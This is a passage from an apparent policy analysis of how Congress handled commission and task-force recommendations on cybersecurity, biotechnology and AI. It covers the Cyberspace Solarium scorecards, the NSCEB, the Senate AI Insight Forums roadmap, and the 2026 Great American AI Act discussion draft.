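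Congress again refused to reorganize itself. The commission wanted each chamber to put cybersecurity under a single select committee, but Ma reports that Congress "has shown no appetite" for this. Congress also has not followed the commission's recommendation to revive the Office of Technology Assessment. Senators who want a select committee on AI are therefore repeating a request that Congress turned down for cybersecurity, even though four members of Congress had made that request.

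### Five years of scores

The commission closed as a government body in late 2021. A nonprofit successor, CSC 2.0, continued its work with a smaller staff. CPO Magazine's *Cyberspace Solarium Commission* reports that most of CSC 2.0's funding comes from a think tank, the Foundation for Defense of Democracies. The fiscal 2021 NDAA had required the commission to review progress every year, and CSC 2.0 took over these reviews. Its fifth review, in October 2025, is the most recent.

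The reviews place each recommendation in one of five categories. The percentages below cover the 82 recommendations from March 2020.

| Score | What it takes | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implemented | A law, an executive order or other definitive action | 22.0% | 30.5% | 40.2% | 47.6% | 35.4% |
| Nearing implementation | A bill or order with a clear path to approval, or partial adoption | 13.4% | 28.0% | 28.0% | 31.7% | 34.1% |
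| On track | A bill or order under consideration, or measurable progress | 43.9% | 26.8% | 22.0% | 12.2% | 17.1% |
| Progress limited | No rejection, but no known action | 15.9% | 12.2% | 8.5% | 7.3% | 11.0% |
| Significant barriers | Little chance of movement unless a crisis prompts it | 4.9% | 2.4% | 1.2% | 1.2% | 2.4% |

In 2025 the number of fully implemented recommendations fell from 39 to 29, the first decline in the series.

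A recommendation can reach the top category as soon as Congress passes a law, even if no agency has acted on it, so the category is closer to enactment than to implementation. However, Ma lowered some scores in 2025 because agencies had lost staff and money, even where the law had not changed. This test was stricter than the written definition, so some of the fall in scores may reflect tougher scoring. If so, some of the earlier scores were probably too high.

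The scorers are also judging whether the government followed their own advice. Mark Montgomery was the commission's executive director and has the same title at CSC 2.0, where King is an adviser. They have an interest in showing that the government listened, which makes a falling score more believable. But they also want Congress to restore the agencies' budgets, and a falling score helps them make that case.

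The review overstates progress in one of its headline claims, that more than three-quarters of the commission's 116 recommendations, including those from later papers, are fully implemented or close to it. Its own chart lists 42 as fully implemented and 37 as close, which is 68 percent of the total.

### How reforms came undone

Ma attributes the decline mainly to budget and staff cuts and a lack of stable leadership at agencies after the change of administration in January 2025. CISA lost nearly a third of its workforce. The National Institute of Standards and Technology dismissed about 500 people, a fifth of its staff.

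The State Department's cyber bureau shows how this can happen to a reform written into law. The commission wanted a bureau to lead cyber diplomacy, and the department opened one in April 2022. Congress gave it a legal basis in the fiscal 2023 NDAA. The bureau helped other countries respond to cyberattacks and worked with allies to keep Chinese companies out of telecommunications networks.

The bureau's first ambassador left on January 20, 2025, and by October President Trump had not nominated a replacement. In April 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio proposed a reorganization that would lower the bureau's rank. As a senator he had called democratic allies "integral to our way of life," and Ma thinks the change contradicts that view. The department also spread its cyber experts across offices and cut the bureau's resources. Ma lowered the recommendation's status from full to partial implementation.

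Reforms that rested on executive action had even less protection. The Biden administration had reestablished a center that combined intelligence on cyber threats from different agencies. Tulsi Gabbard announced its closure in August 2025, as part of the same cuts that affected the weapons of mass destruction center. The closure ended monthly classified briefings for companies that run critical infrastructure. Biden had also put security requirements into federal contracts by executive order. In April 2025, Trump ordered agencies to rewrite the contracting rules and remove provisions that no statute required, including cybersecurity safeguards.

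A statute can preserve an office, but it doesn't guarantee that the office has a leader or enough staff. Funding offers more protection, and Congress provided it in some cases. The administration asked to cut CISA's budget by nearly 17 percent, and House appropriators approved a cut of about 5 percent. Appropriators in both chambers rejected a $325 million cut to the standards agency and increased its budget instead.

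The problem persisted after the 2025 review. In September 2026, *The Cyber Gap*, by Ferren, Segal and Doshi, still urged the government to "rebuild federal capacity" against Chinese hacking.

A commission on AI could face the same problem. If it persuaded Congress to create an office to test frontier models, a later administration could leave the director's job empty or let the technical staff go. A count of enacted recommendations would not show this. The cyberspace commission's scores showed it only because someone was still funding an annual review four years after the commission closed.

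### The biotechnology commission

Congress placed the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB) in the legislative branch and asked it to review advances in "emerging biotechnology and associated technologies," according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology* (2025). These technologies include gene editing and engineered microbes that make chemicals, materials and drugs.

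Senator Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, chairs the biotechnology commission, which had 11 members when its report came out, according to PharmaVoice. The other legislators are Senator Alex Padilla and Representative Ro Khanna, both California Democrats, and Representative Stephanie Bice, an Oklahoma Republican. Eric Schmidt, who had led the AI commission, was also a member.

The commission published *Charting the Future of Biotechnology* in April 2025, after more than 1,800 consultations. It made 49 recommendations and warned that the United States had about three years to act before China gained a lead that might be permanent. BioCentury quotes the commission's summary of its strategy: "make America innovate faster, and slow China down."

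The commission asked the government to spend at least $15 billion over five years, which it hoped would also attract private investment. It also wanted a national office to coordinate biotechnology policy across the many agencies that share responsibility for it.

The biotechnology commission wanted simpler routes to market and fewer requirements for products that regulators already understand. Khanna said in a statement published by Capitol Releases that "outdated regulations" were stifling American ingenuity. The commission also wanted biosecurity measures, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA to make it harder to buy the genetic material for a dangerous pathogen.

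The report was out of date in one important respect when it appeared. BioCentury notes that the commission finished it before the Trump administration froze billions of dollars in university research funding and pushed a quarter of the Food and Drug Administration's staff out of government. Faster approval is harder with fewer people to review applications.

The commission planned to spend 18 months promoting its recommendations, according to CSIS's *Understanding the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology Report*. By June 2026, the commission had taken a roadshow to 22 states.

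### What Congress took up

Within days of the report, Young introduced a bill to create the national coordination office. More than a year later, the House Appropriations Committee had still only recognized the importance of central coordination. In response to the commission's call for faster approvals, the committee had so far only asked the White House budget office to report on how much agencies spend on biotechnology and where their regulations overlap or leave gaps.

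The defense bill moved faster, and in July 2025 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a version that included a Pentagon Biotechnology Management Office, a department-wide biotechnology strategy, and ethical guidelines for using biotechnology in the armed forces. NSCEB's *SASC Recognizes Importance of Biotechnology in Shaping Conventional Warfare* (2025) lists funding increases that total $182 million, of which $157 million was for a single Navy laboratory, while the commission's request works out to $3 billion a year.

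The final act, which Trump signed in December 2025, kept the management office and gave the Pentagon new authority to fund biological manufacturing, according to Goodwin's *BIOSECURE Act Included in Final Draft NDAA Compromise Text* (2025).

The same act contained the BIOSECURE Act, which will stop federal agencies from contracting for work with companies that use equipment or services from "biotechnology companies of concern" to do that work. The law also restricts grants (Baker McKenzie, 2026) and allows up to five years to adjust existing contracts. It mainly targets Chinese suppliers with military ties. A company can still use these suppliers if it gives up federal money, but Morrison Foerster (2025) expects the potential loss to force most companies to comply.

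The commission supported this kind of restriction but did not originate it. Legislators introduced the bill in the 2023–2024 Congress, before the commission's report, and negotiators cut it from the previous year's NDAA at the last minute. One objection was that the companies it named had too little chance to defend themselves. Supporters then revised the bill.

NSCEB (2026) reported in its own July tally that, as of June 1, 26 provisions reflecting its recommendations "either in full or in part" had become law, and the House or Senate had taken some bipartisan action on 36 recommendations. The first figure doesn't show that Congress adopted 26 of the 49 recommendations, because several provisions can reflect a single recommendation. The tally also counts a provision that adopts a small part of a recommendation the same as one that adopts all of it.

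The newsletter also argues that China is "actively running the NSCEB's playbook" and that Congress should therefore move faster. This is weak evidence of the commission's influence. An article quoted in the same newsletter describes biotechnology as a Chinese strategic priority for the past 20 years, so the policy long predates the commission's report.

More proposals are in the fiscal 2027 defense bill. According to NSCEB's *Senate Committee Again Advances Biotech Priorities for Defense* (2026), the Senate committee's version would require the Pentagon to develop a framework for assessing and reducing the biosecurity risks of AI models, and would bar it from buying models that fail to meet the framework. As of October, the bill had passed the full House but had only cleared committee in the Senate (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense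 Authorization*, 2026).

### Safety and progress

The two commissions weighed safety against progress differently. The cyberspace commission thought that companies were leaving the country exposed and that the government should impose some duties on them. The biotechnology commission was more worried that the United States would move too slowly, so it asked for faster approvals and presented biosecurity as part of leading the field responsibly.

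Both the duties and the faster approvals ran into difficulty in Congress. The table shows the status of some of the main proposals, as of the 2025 review for cybersecurity and mid-2026 for biotechnology.

| Type of proposal | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New federal office | National Cyber Director | Enacted within a year |
| New defense office | Pentagon biotechnology office | Enacted within a year |
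| Duty to report | Companies must report major cyber incidents | Enacted in 2022, with the final rule still unfinished in 2025 |
| Liability | Makers of finished products answer for known security flaws | Not enacted |
| National standard | Data privacy and breach notification laws | Not enacted |
| Faster approval | Simpler routes to market for biotechnology products | House appropriators asked for a report |
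| Large new spending | $15 billion for biotechnology | Small increases, mainly for defense |

The incident reporting requirement is the most important exception to the pattern, because it places a legal duty on private companies. It passed about a year after a ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline disrupted fuel supplies along the East Coast and made the requirement much easier to argue for. Legislators later criticized CISA's draft rule as too broad and burdensome, and the agency's departing director warned that the new duty could conflict with other reporting rules.

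An agency can sometimes impose a duty without a new law. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, used its existing powers to make public companies disclose serious cyber incidents. That carried out another of the cyberspace commission's recommendations.

Efforts to hold companies liable for insecure products, by contrast, have lost ground. In January 2025 Biden ordered federal contractors to submit evidence that they had developed their software securely, but Trump removed that requirement five months later. A voluntary security label for household devices also stalled after the head of the Federal Communications Commission began investigating the company that ran the program over its ties to China.

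Biosecurity rules for private companies have also been slow to arrive. In August 2026, *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) was still making recommendations on DNA screening, and it included an appendix of about 15 pages of legislative proposals on biosecurity and AI. A House Science Committee subcommittee held a hearing on the subject in September, *Balancing Biotechnology Innovation and Biosecurity* (2026).

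A proposal's chances in Congress therefore depended less on whether it favored safety or progress than on whom it affected. Congress readily created offices and gave agencies new tasks, especially at the Pentagon, where the armed services committees could write the provisions themselves. It was slower to change what private companies must do or how civilian agencies regulate them. BIOSECURE falls between these two kinds of proposal because it controls private companies through federal purchasing. The proposed Pentagon rule on AI models would work the same way.

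For AI, this suggests that a law requiring serious incidents to be reported is more likely to pass than one imposing liability for the harm a model causes. Rules on what the government may buy would be even easier to pass, but they would not apply to a company that sells only to the public.

### What the legislators added

Both commissions included serving legislators who could sponsor their proposals in Congress. Young and Padilla introduced the Web of Biological Data Act, which would give researchers a single place to find federal biological data. All four legislators on the biotechnology commission sponsor a bill to sequence the genes of plants, animals and microbes on public lands, and the bill's supporters range from Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, to Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat.

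It is harder to establish whether having legislators as members helped get recommendations enacted. The cyberspace commission, which had four, counted about 25 of its recommendations in the fiscal 2021 NDAA, against 19 for the AI commission. The legislators could account for the difference, but the commissions also covered different subjects, and each did its own counting. Draft text and good timing seem to explain most of the AI commission's success.

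Of the four legislators, only King was still in Congress when the reforms began to weaken. Sasse and Langevin had left in January 2023 and Gallagher in April 2024. But the score kept rising through 2024, which suggests that the change of administration did more damage than their departures.

Legislators would hold about the same share of the voting seats on the Warner–Rounds commission as on the biotechnology commission, and could introduce its recommendations as bills the day it reported. But the cyberspace and biotechnology commissions worked on subjects where both parties already saw China as the main threat, and Young and Padilla could sponsor the same bills without much risk. Republican and Democratic legislators would find it harder to cosponsor a bill on taxing the gains from AI or slowing its development.

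## The Senate AI Insight Forums and the 2024 roadmap

In 2023 four senators tried to prepare the Senate for AI legislation without creating a commission. Chuck Schumer, the New York Democrat who was then majority leader, worked with Martin Heinrich, a New Mexico Democrat, and two Republicans, Mike Rounds of South Dakota and Todd Young of Indiana. They held nine private "AI Insight Forums" that autumn and published a roadmap for legislation in May 2024. Schumer's position gave them an advantage that no commission has, because the majority leader largely decides which bills reach the Senate floor. Even so, Congress has enacted few of their recommendations.

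### How the forums worked

Schumer announced the forums in June 2023, arguing that the "traditional approach of committee hearings" was not enough for AI. Senators attended briefings over the summer, including the first classified session for the whole Senate that dealt only with AI. The forums ran from September 13 to December 6.

The four hosts moderated the forums and invited every other senator and relevant staff. They kept out the public and the press, though they later published the participants' names and links to their written statements. At the opening forum, the senators in the audience could not ask questions. Later sessions were freer but short. At the one on high-impact uses of AI, such as lending and health care, 16 people shared about two hours.

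Miller (2023), in *US Senate AI ‘Insight Forum’ Tracker*, recorded who came to each session.

| Forum | Invited participants | Among them | Senators besides the hosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening session, September 13 | 22 | Elon Musk; Sam Altman of OpenAI; Mark Zuckerberg of Meta; the president of the AFL-CIO, a federation of unions | More than 65, counting the hosts |
| Innovation, October 24 | 21 | The investor Marc Andreessen; the head of the NAACP, a civil rights group | No full list |
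| Workforce, November 1 | 15 | Leaders from five unions; the economist Daron Acemoglu | No full list |
| High-impact uses, November 1 | 16 | The head of Clearview AI, a facial recognition company; the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan | No full list |
| Elections, November 8 | 18 | Election officials; Google, Meta and Microsoft | 11 over the whole day |
| Privacy and liability, November 8 | 16 | The dating company Match Group; consumer and civil rights groups | 11 over the whole day |
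| Transparency and copyright, November 29 | 19 | Sony Music; the actors' union | 5 |
| Long-term risks, December 6 | 17 | The AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell; Anthropic and OpenAI | 2 |
| National security, December 6 | 21 | The defense companies Palantir and Anduril; Eric Schmidt; the American Civil Liberties Union | 5 |

These numbers add up to 165, which matches the total in *2023's most pleasant surprise* (Lazzaro, 2023). The roadmap's appendix lists 31 people for the opening session, apparently because it includes colleagues who came with the invited leaders. It lists five people at more than one forum, including Schmidt and Ylli Bajraktari, the former leaders of NSCAI.

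Attendance by senators fell sharply after the opening session. Bill Cassidy of Louisiana is the only Republican besides Rounds and Young on Miller's lists for the last five forums. The lists may be incomplete, because Mike Capps, a software executive who spoke at the seventh forum, told Lazzaro that many other senators had dropped in to listen. He also saw about 80 congressional staff members taking notes, which matters because staff do much of the work of writing bills.

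Capps thought meeting behind closed doors had helped because no senator was trying to produce a partisan moment for television. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, called private sessions for large technology companies a "terrible precedent."

Schumer opened the forum on long-term risks by giving each of the 17 participants 30 seconds to estimate the chances that artificial general intelligence would end in disaster and that it would go well. Several put the chance of disaster at zero. Russell told Miller that these were almost exactly the people with a financial interest in AI. He also rejected the question because the outcome depends on what people decide to do, so it shouldn't be forecast like the weather.

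### What the senators asked for

The Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group's roadmap, *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), is 31 pages long. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) counted more than 80 recommendations in it. Unlike NSCAI, the senators included no draft statutes. They mostly asked "the relevant committees" to act, often without naming one.

The roadmap's largest request was for federal spending on non-defense AI to reach "at least $32 billion per year" as soon as possible, the level NSCAI had recommended in its final report. It also called for emergency appropriations to close the gap in the meantime.

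Most news reports gave the $32 billion as a yearly sum, but the Associated Press report *Chuck Schumer-led group calls for $32 billion emergency spending on AI* (Jalonick, 2024) gave it as a total for the next three years. The working group's text supports the yearly figure. The mistake may come from NSCAI's schedule, which the roadmap's appendix repeats: $8 billion in fiscal 2024, $16 billion in 2025, and $32 billion in 2026 and each later year. Under that schedule, spending would have taken three years to reach $32 billion a year and would have totaled $56 billion over those years.

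The wording of the other requests varied a great deal. The senators firmly supported some measures:

- passing the CREATE AI Act, which would give researchers access to computing power and data
- funding the federal AI Safety Institute and its work on testing
- a "strong comprehensive" federal data privacy law
- new laws on retraining workers and on AI-generated images of child sexual abuse
- new laws to support research on the risks of AI.

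The senators asked committees only to "consider" or "explore" many of the measures that would restrict companies. For example, committees were to consider whether developers needed clearer legal liability for harm and whether companies should have to tell the public more about their AI systems. The senators added that any transparency rules should "not inhibit innovation."

Schumer had called innovation his "North Star," and the roadmap's first and longest section of recommendations is about supporting it. That section contains the spending target and most of the specific programs.

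On existing harms, the senators said that consumer protection and civil rights laws should apply to AI, and asked committees to look for gaps. They said little about discrimination beyond acknowledging that "some have concerns about the potential for disparate impact." In *US Senate AI Report Meets Mostly Disappointment, Condemnation*, a collection of responses (Miller and Hendrix, 2024), the law professor Spencer Overton pointed out that the word "bias" appears only three times in the roadmap, twice in the appendix.

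The senators took catastrophic risk seriously but proposed few rules for it. They encouraged companies to test their systems and not to release any that failed industry standards, which left the decision about release to the companies. They asked committees to consider regulating AI systems according to their capabilities, and to work out when the law should require testing before release. They also wanted a way to decide when an AI system would be so dangerous in an adversary's hands that the government should classify it, as it does nuclear weapons data.

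Disagreement at the forum on long-term risks may explain some of this caution. According to the roadmap's summary, participants "varied substantially" in how worried they were, but mostly agreed on the need for more research. The senators' firm requests on safety were likewise for research and testing.

### What became of the requests

Schumer said in November 2023 that AI legislation would take "months, not days, not years." After publishing the roadmap, he hoped committees would produce bipartisan bills the Senate could pass by the end of 2024 (Frazier 2024, *The Road to Regulating AI*). Democrats lost the Senate in November 2024, and Schumer stopped being majority leader in January 2025.

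The table gives the fate of the main requests. A pending bill will lapse on January 3, 2027, if Congress has not passed it.

| Request | How firmly the senators asked | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| $32 billion a year for non-defense AI | Firmly | Dropped; Congress passed no emergency AI spending law before its term ended in January 2025 |
| CREATE AI Act | Firmly | Pending; approved by a House committee in June 2026 |
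| Money for the AI Safety Institute | Firmly | Enacted in part; up to $10 million for the renamed institute in fiscal 2026 |
| Federal data privacy law | Firmly | Not enacted as of October 2025 |
| Law on AI-generated child abuse images | Firmly | Pending; a House bill had not moved by June 2026 |
| Laws on retraining workers | Firmly | Pending; a House committee approved an AI training bill in June 2026 |
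| Labels for AI-generated election content | Encouraged | Dropped in that Congress; the bills lapsed in January 2025 |
| Law on intimate images shared without consent | Supported "consideration" | Enacted in May 2025 as the TAKE IT DOWN Act |
| Rules for the riskiest AI systems | Asked committees to consider them | Pending; a House bill proposes audits |
| Notice to Congress about autonomous weapons | Asked committees to assess the need | Enacted in part in the fiscal 2026 NDAA |
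| Policy on artificial general intelligence | Asked committees to study it and develop a policy | Enacted in part, for the Pentagon only |
| Limits on the energy costs of AI | Asked committees to keep working on it | Pending; the House passed a bill in September 2026 |

Congress was no more likely to enact the firm requests than the tentative ones. This pattern and the individual cases both suggest that the senators' support had little effect on what Congress passed.

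**The CREATE AI Act** would put into law the National AI Research Resource, which NSCAI also wanted. Heinrich, Young and Rounds introduced the bill with Cory Booker, a New Jersey Democrat, in July 2023, before the first forum. It lapsed at the end of that Congress, and members introduced new versions in the next one. The House Science Committee approved its version 29 to 0 on June 25, 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Senators had introduced theirs only that April (AIP's *Creating Resources for Every American To Experiment with Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

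The bill still had not become law three years after its introduction, despite support from both parties, the Chamber of Commerce and three of the four forum hosts. One reason may be that the National Science Foundation has run the resource as a pilot program since 2024, which makes a statute less urgent.

**The AI Safety Institute** is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The same House committee unanimously approved a bill that would put it into law and authorize $20 million a year. The sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called that amount "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, but withdrew his amendment so members could settle the figure later.

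The **TAKE IT DOWN Act** makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI, and requires online platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. The forums contributed little to it. Its sponsors, Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, introduced it a month after the roadmap came out. The roadmap's summaries of the nine sessions do not mention intimate images, although Klobuchar had attended forums on three days. Cruz has traced the bill to a Texas teenager whose classmate made fake nude pictures of her. The bill addressed a specific harm with identifiable victims, and the House passed it 409 to 2.

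**The defense bill.** The fiscal 2026 NDAA's provisions on autonomous weapons and on planning for artificial general intelligence resemble requests in the roadmap, but that does not establish that the roadmap was their source. Like NSCAI's proposals, these provisions were easier to enact through a defense bill.

Schumer expected early progress on elections because Klobuchar already had bills. A Senate committee took up three of them on the day the senators published the roadmap, but none became law in that Congress.

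In September 2026 the House passed a bill to protect residents from the energy costs of data centers. When its Senate sponsor asked for a quick vote without a roll call, Heinrich, one of the forum hosts, blocked it (International Business Times' *The House Passed a Bill To Curb The Cost Of AI*, 2026). Democrats argued that the bill did not go far enough (CBS News' *Senate Democrats block House-passed data center bill aimed at addressing energy costs*). The hosts' agreement that energy costs were a problem did not commit any of them to a particular bill.

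There is also now a bill to regulate the most advanced models. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes a July proposal for audits and transparency reports that came out of a larger House effort. AI-generated child abuse images have received less attention. In June, a tracker from the law firm Steptoe (2026) still listed the House bill against such material as "Introduced".

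### Did the forums delay regulation?

The sharpest criticism came from the AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the power of technology companies. Its directors, Kak and Myers West, called the forums "a stalling tactic" that diverted the momentum for regulation into "a closed door industry-dominated process."

Within days of the roadmap, AI Now and other nonprofit and academic groups published a "shadow report." It collected existing research and proposals on subjects they thought the senators had neglected, such as civil rights, surveillance and the concentration of the AI market in a few companies. Myers West called it "the evidence base that you could have run with from day one" (Hendrix 2024, *Reading the "Shadow Report" on US AI Policy*). Another contributor, Cynthia Conti-Cook of the Surveillance Resistance Lab, said that companies had managed to "purchase a great deal of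 delay."

The organizers answered that senators had to understand AI before they could legislate, and that only committees could write the bills. The roadmap describes the forums as a complement to the committees, needed because so many committees have jurisdiction over AI. When the roadmap was released, Schumer said that if anything was going to happen, "it's going to be done by the committees," according to FedScoop.

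Some senators learned from the forums. Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, said she had expected a "nothingburger" from the first session but "learned a lot." Capps found the senators he met well informed. But most senators attended at most the opening forum, where they could not ask questions. The forums therefore probably taught the hosts and staff more than the other senators whose votes a bill would need.

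The senators could have asked committees to act on existing proposals while the forums continued. Congress already had NSCAI's draft bills, and the German Marshall Fund's *Taking Stock of the First AI Insight Forum* disputed the claim that lawmakers were "starting from scratch," since Congress and federal agencies had already taken a number of actions on AI. In May 2024, Schumer called the committee chairs together to urge them to advance AI bills. Nasser Eledroos of Color of Change, a civil rights group that took part in both a forum and the shadow report, then asked why that could not have happened seven or eight months earlier.

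The delay left the committees less than eight months to act on the roadmap before that Congress ended, and a national election fell within that period.

However, the forums did not stop anyone from legislating. Three Senate committees or subcommittees held AI hearings in the week of the first forum, and senators introduced several AI bills that autumn. Congress has since had two years with no forums to wait for. In September 2026, disagreement among senators stalled bipartisan talks, and St. George still expected no vote on AI regulation soon (*AI regulation stalls in Congress as House votes on data center costs*, 2026). The forums probably delayed Congress by some months, but they were not the main reason it failed to regulate AI.

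A better criticism is that the forums avoided that disagreement. At the opening session, Schumer asked whether the government should play a role in regulating AI, and every participant raised a hand. Young said in November that he had expected more disagreement and found none that was "very significant." But people who agree that the government should play some role can still disagree about every rule it might adopt. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who attended the second forum, said that what remained was "a question of degree." The roadmap left most of those questions to the committees.

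### Did the forums favor industry?

The participant lists only partly support the charge that industry dominated. Of the 108 people at the first six forums, 44 came from industry, 14 from universities and nearly 40 from civil society, which in Miller's count includes unions and think tanks. The imbalance was greatest at two sessions. The opening forum drew by far the most senators and press attention, and about 60 percent of its participants were well-known figures from technology companies. Miller judged the national security forum the least balanced. It had two civil society groups and one union among 21 participants, and Schumer directed his first questions to Schmidt.

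AI Now appears on none of the lists, and many of the other groups behind the shadow report did not take part either. This gave them a personal reason to object to the guest list, but it does not make their objection wrong.

The critics have a stronger case on the recommendations than on the guest list. Union leaders made up a third of the workforce forum. The nurses' union wanted a legal right to bargain over AI and a rule requiring employers to prove AI safe before using it. The roadmap instead encourages "efforts to ensure" that workers and others are consulted, along with laws on training. Companies at the innovation forum focused on federal research funding, which became the roadmap's most specific request. The Chamber of Commerce wrote that many of the recommendations matched its own, and IBM's chief executive promised to help carry them out.

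This does not prove that companies dictated the roadmap. The senators reported that everyone at the innovation forum, which included the NAACP and a union representative, supported the spending target. The shadow report also supported some public investment in AI, though Myers West worried that the money would end up with the same few companies. And the senators endorsed a strong privacy law, which Access Now, a digital rights group, praised in an otherwise critical statement.

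A simpler explanation is that the four hosts included only what they could all support. Both parties can easily endorse research spending in a document that does not itself provide the money, while liability and discrimination divide them. Alondra Nelson, a former White House science official who attended the innovation forum, described the result as "whittled down by compromise." Companies still benefited, because the roadmap firmly supported the funding they wanted without firmly supporting new liability.

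The senators' reliance on committees also explains less than they suggested. NSCAI depended on committees too, but it gave them draft text in time for the defense bill. The forums had no deadline for producing legislation. When they ended on December 6, 2023, Rounds said it was time for the committees to step in, but the hosts took more than five months to give them a list of subjects. By contrast, the Warner–Rounds commission bill sets a deadline for recommending legislation.

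## The House AI task force and the draft federal law of 2026

In February 2024, while the hosts of the Senate forums were still writing their roadmap, Speaker Mike Johnson and the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, announced a House group with a similar assignment, the Bipartisan House Task Force on Artificial Intelligence. They appointed 12 members each, with Jay Obernolte as chair and Ted Lieu as co-chair. The members agreed on a long report that December. In June 2026 Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft federal AI law, and a group of Democrats that Lieu helps lead rejected it the same day.

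### A report both parties could sign

House leaders had wanted a series of legislative proposals, according to NOTUS's *The Long-Awaited House AI Report Has Lots of Recommendations*. The task force heard from more than 100 experts, including executives, officials, engineers and legal scholars, and wrote a report instead of bills. According to Iyer and Hendrix (2024) in *Reactions to the Bipartisan US House AI Task Force Report*, the report has 66 findings and 89 recommendations in 15 chapters. Its subjects range from national security to agriculture.

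The report set out seven principles for Congress:

- Ask whether AI has created a new problem or only changed an old one that existing law covers.
- Promote innovation.
- Protect people against AI's risks and harms.
- Help the government use AI.
- Leave regulation to the agencies that already oversee each sector.
- Proceed in small steps.
- Keep people at the center of AI policy.

The fifth and sixth principles weigh against both a new AI regulator and a single comprehensive law. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce welcomed this "sector-specific, risk-based approach" in *U.S. Chamber Applauds Bipartisan House Task Force Report on AI* (2024). *Unpacking the Final Report of the Bipartisan House Task Force on AI* (Kudrin, Lorch and Ghaffari-Tabrizi, 2025) describes the proposals as focused on the global race for AI leadership.

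The report devoted a chapter to preemption but took no position on it. It explained that Congress could set a floor, which lets states add stricter rules, or a ceiling, which does not, and could displace some state rules while leaving others in place. It recommended a study of the federal and state laws that already affect AI. The task force had 12 members from each party, and a study may have been all they could agree on.

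NOTUS judged quick action unlikely, and none followed. But the task force left behind a group of legislators who knew the subject and one another. Task force members Obernolte, Lieu, Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer later joined the House AI safety caucus.

### The moratorium of 2025

In May 2025, without waiting for the study, the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The bill included no federal safety rules to replace them.

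Republicans had put the moratorium in a budget bill because such bills need only a simple majority in the Senate. Ted Cruz, who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, tied it to federal broadband money and then negotiated a five-year version with Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who worried that it would block state laws protecting children and musicians. Blackburn then abandoned the deal and moved to strike the whole provision, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 on July 1 to remove it.

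That margin exaggerates the opposition to the moratorium. Even Cruz voted to remove it once the compromise had collapsed. By November, Quinlan reported, Republicans were again seeking votes for preemption, this time through the defense bill. States resisted that attempt too, with 36 state attorneys general opposing a federal ban that month, according to McGuireWoods' *The Great American AI Act* (2026).

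Both attempts asked states to give up their laws and offered them nothing in return, so neither showed whether Congress would accept preemption as part of a trade that gave companies one set of national rules and the public federal safety rules. Obernolte wanted to try such a trade. According to the Institute for Law & AI, he spent months trying to get a Democrat to sign on before Trahan negotiated a text with him.

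### What the June draft contained

On June 4, 2026, Obernolte and Trahan released the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act as a 269-page discussion draft, a text for public comment not yet introduced as a bill. Two more Republicans, Scott Franklin of Florida and Erin Houchin of Indiana, and two more Democrats, Scott Peters of California and Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia, joined them.

According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*, a frontier developer with more than $500 million in revenue would have to write, publish and follow a safety framework. The framework would cover how the company measures catastrophic risk, how it protects its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, and how it decides whether to use a model internally or release it.

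Any frontier developer, large or small, would also have to publish a report on each new frontier model no later than the model's release. Developers would have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the government, or 24 hours if lives were at immediate risk. Fines could reach $1 million a day.

The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation would license private auditors, called "independent verification organizations," and each large developer would have to hire one. The auditor would check whether the company's framework was good enough and whether the company was following it. Employees who reported violations of federal AI law could win reinstatement and double back pay if their company retaliated.

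The draft would have put the center into law and authorized $100 million a year for it from 2027 to 2029, at least ten times its fiscal 2026 funding. It would also have let the center charge fees to auditors and large developers, and pay technical experts above the normal federal scale. But the center's safety standards would have been voluntary, and it could have licensed the people who judged a company's framework but not dictated the framework's contents.

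In exchange, the draft would displace any state or local law "specifically targeting the development of AI models" for three years. States could still regulate how people use AI, apply general laws to AI companies and let injured people sue under common law. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) points out that the federal transparency and audit duties would also expire after three years, and that the drafters had borrowed them from state laws. The state laws most at risk were California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a frontier safety bill that Illinois had just passed.

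American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* observes that development is hard to separate from use. If a state required chatbots to refuse to discuss methods of suicide with children, a company might comply by filtering conversations, which suggests a rule about use, or by retraining the model, which suggests a rule about development. Under the draft, a court would probably have had to decide which kind of rule it was.

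### What carried over from the task force

Franklin, who had served on the task force, said that the draft built on its work. One section on education does so explicitly, directing the National Science Foundation to support a teacher corps and computer science classes "consistent with recommendations of the House AI Task Force."

The draft went much further on preemption than the task force, which had asked for a study of federal and state rules before Congress decided anything. The draft would displace the state laws without such a study, and it called for a study only of federal rules that hold AI back.

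The draft's safety duties also depart from the report, which favored regulating sector by sector in small steps. The draft would subject frontier developers in every industry to reporting requirements, licensed auditors and daily fines. It keeps the older approach for the *use* of AI, which it leaves to existing agencies and the states. Some departure from the report is unsurprising, because AI models and state law both changed a great deal in the 18 months between the two documents.

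Some of the task force's interests led to more limited proposals. When the report came out, Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, argued for secure digital identification. He said it had spared other countries the kind of fraud that cost the United States $60 billion to $120 billion during the pandemic. Trahan's summary lists higher fines for fraud committed with AI, but no digital ID.

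### Why the agreement did not hold

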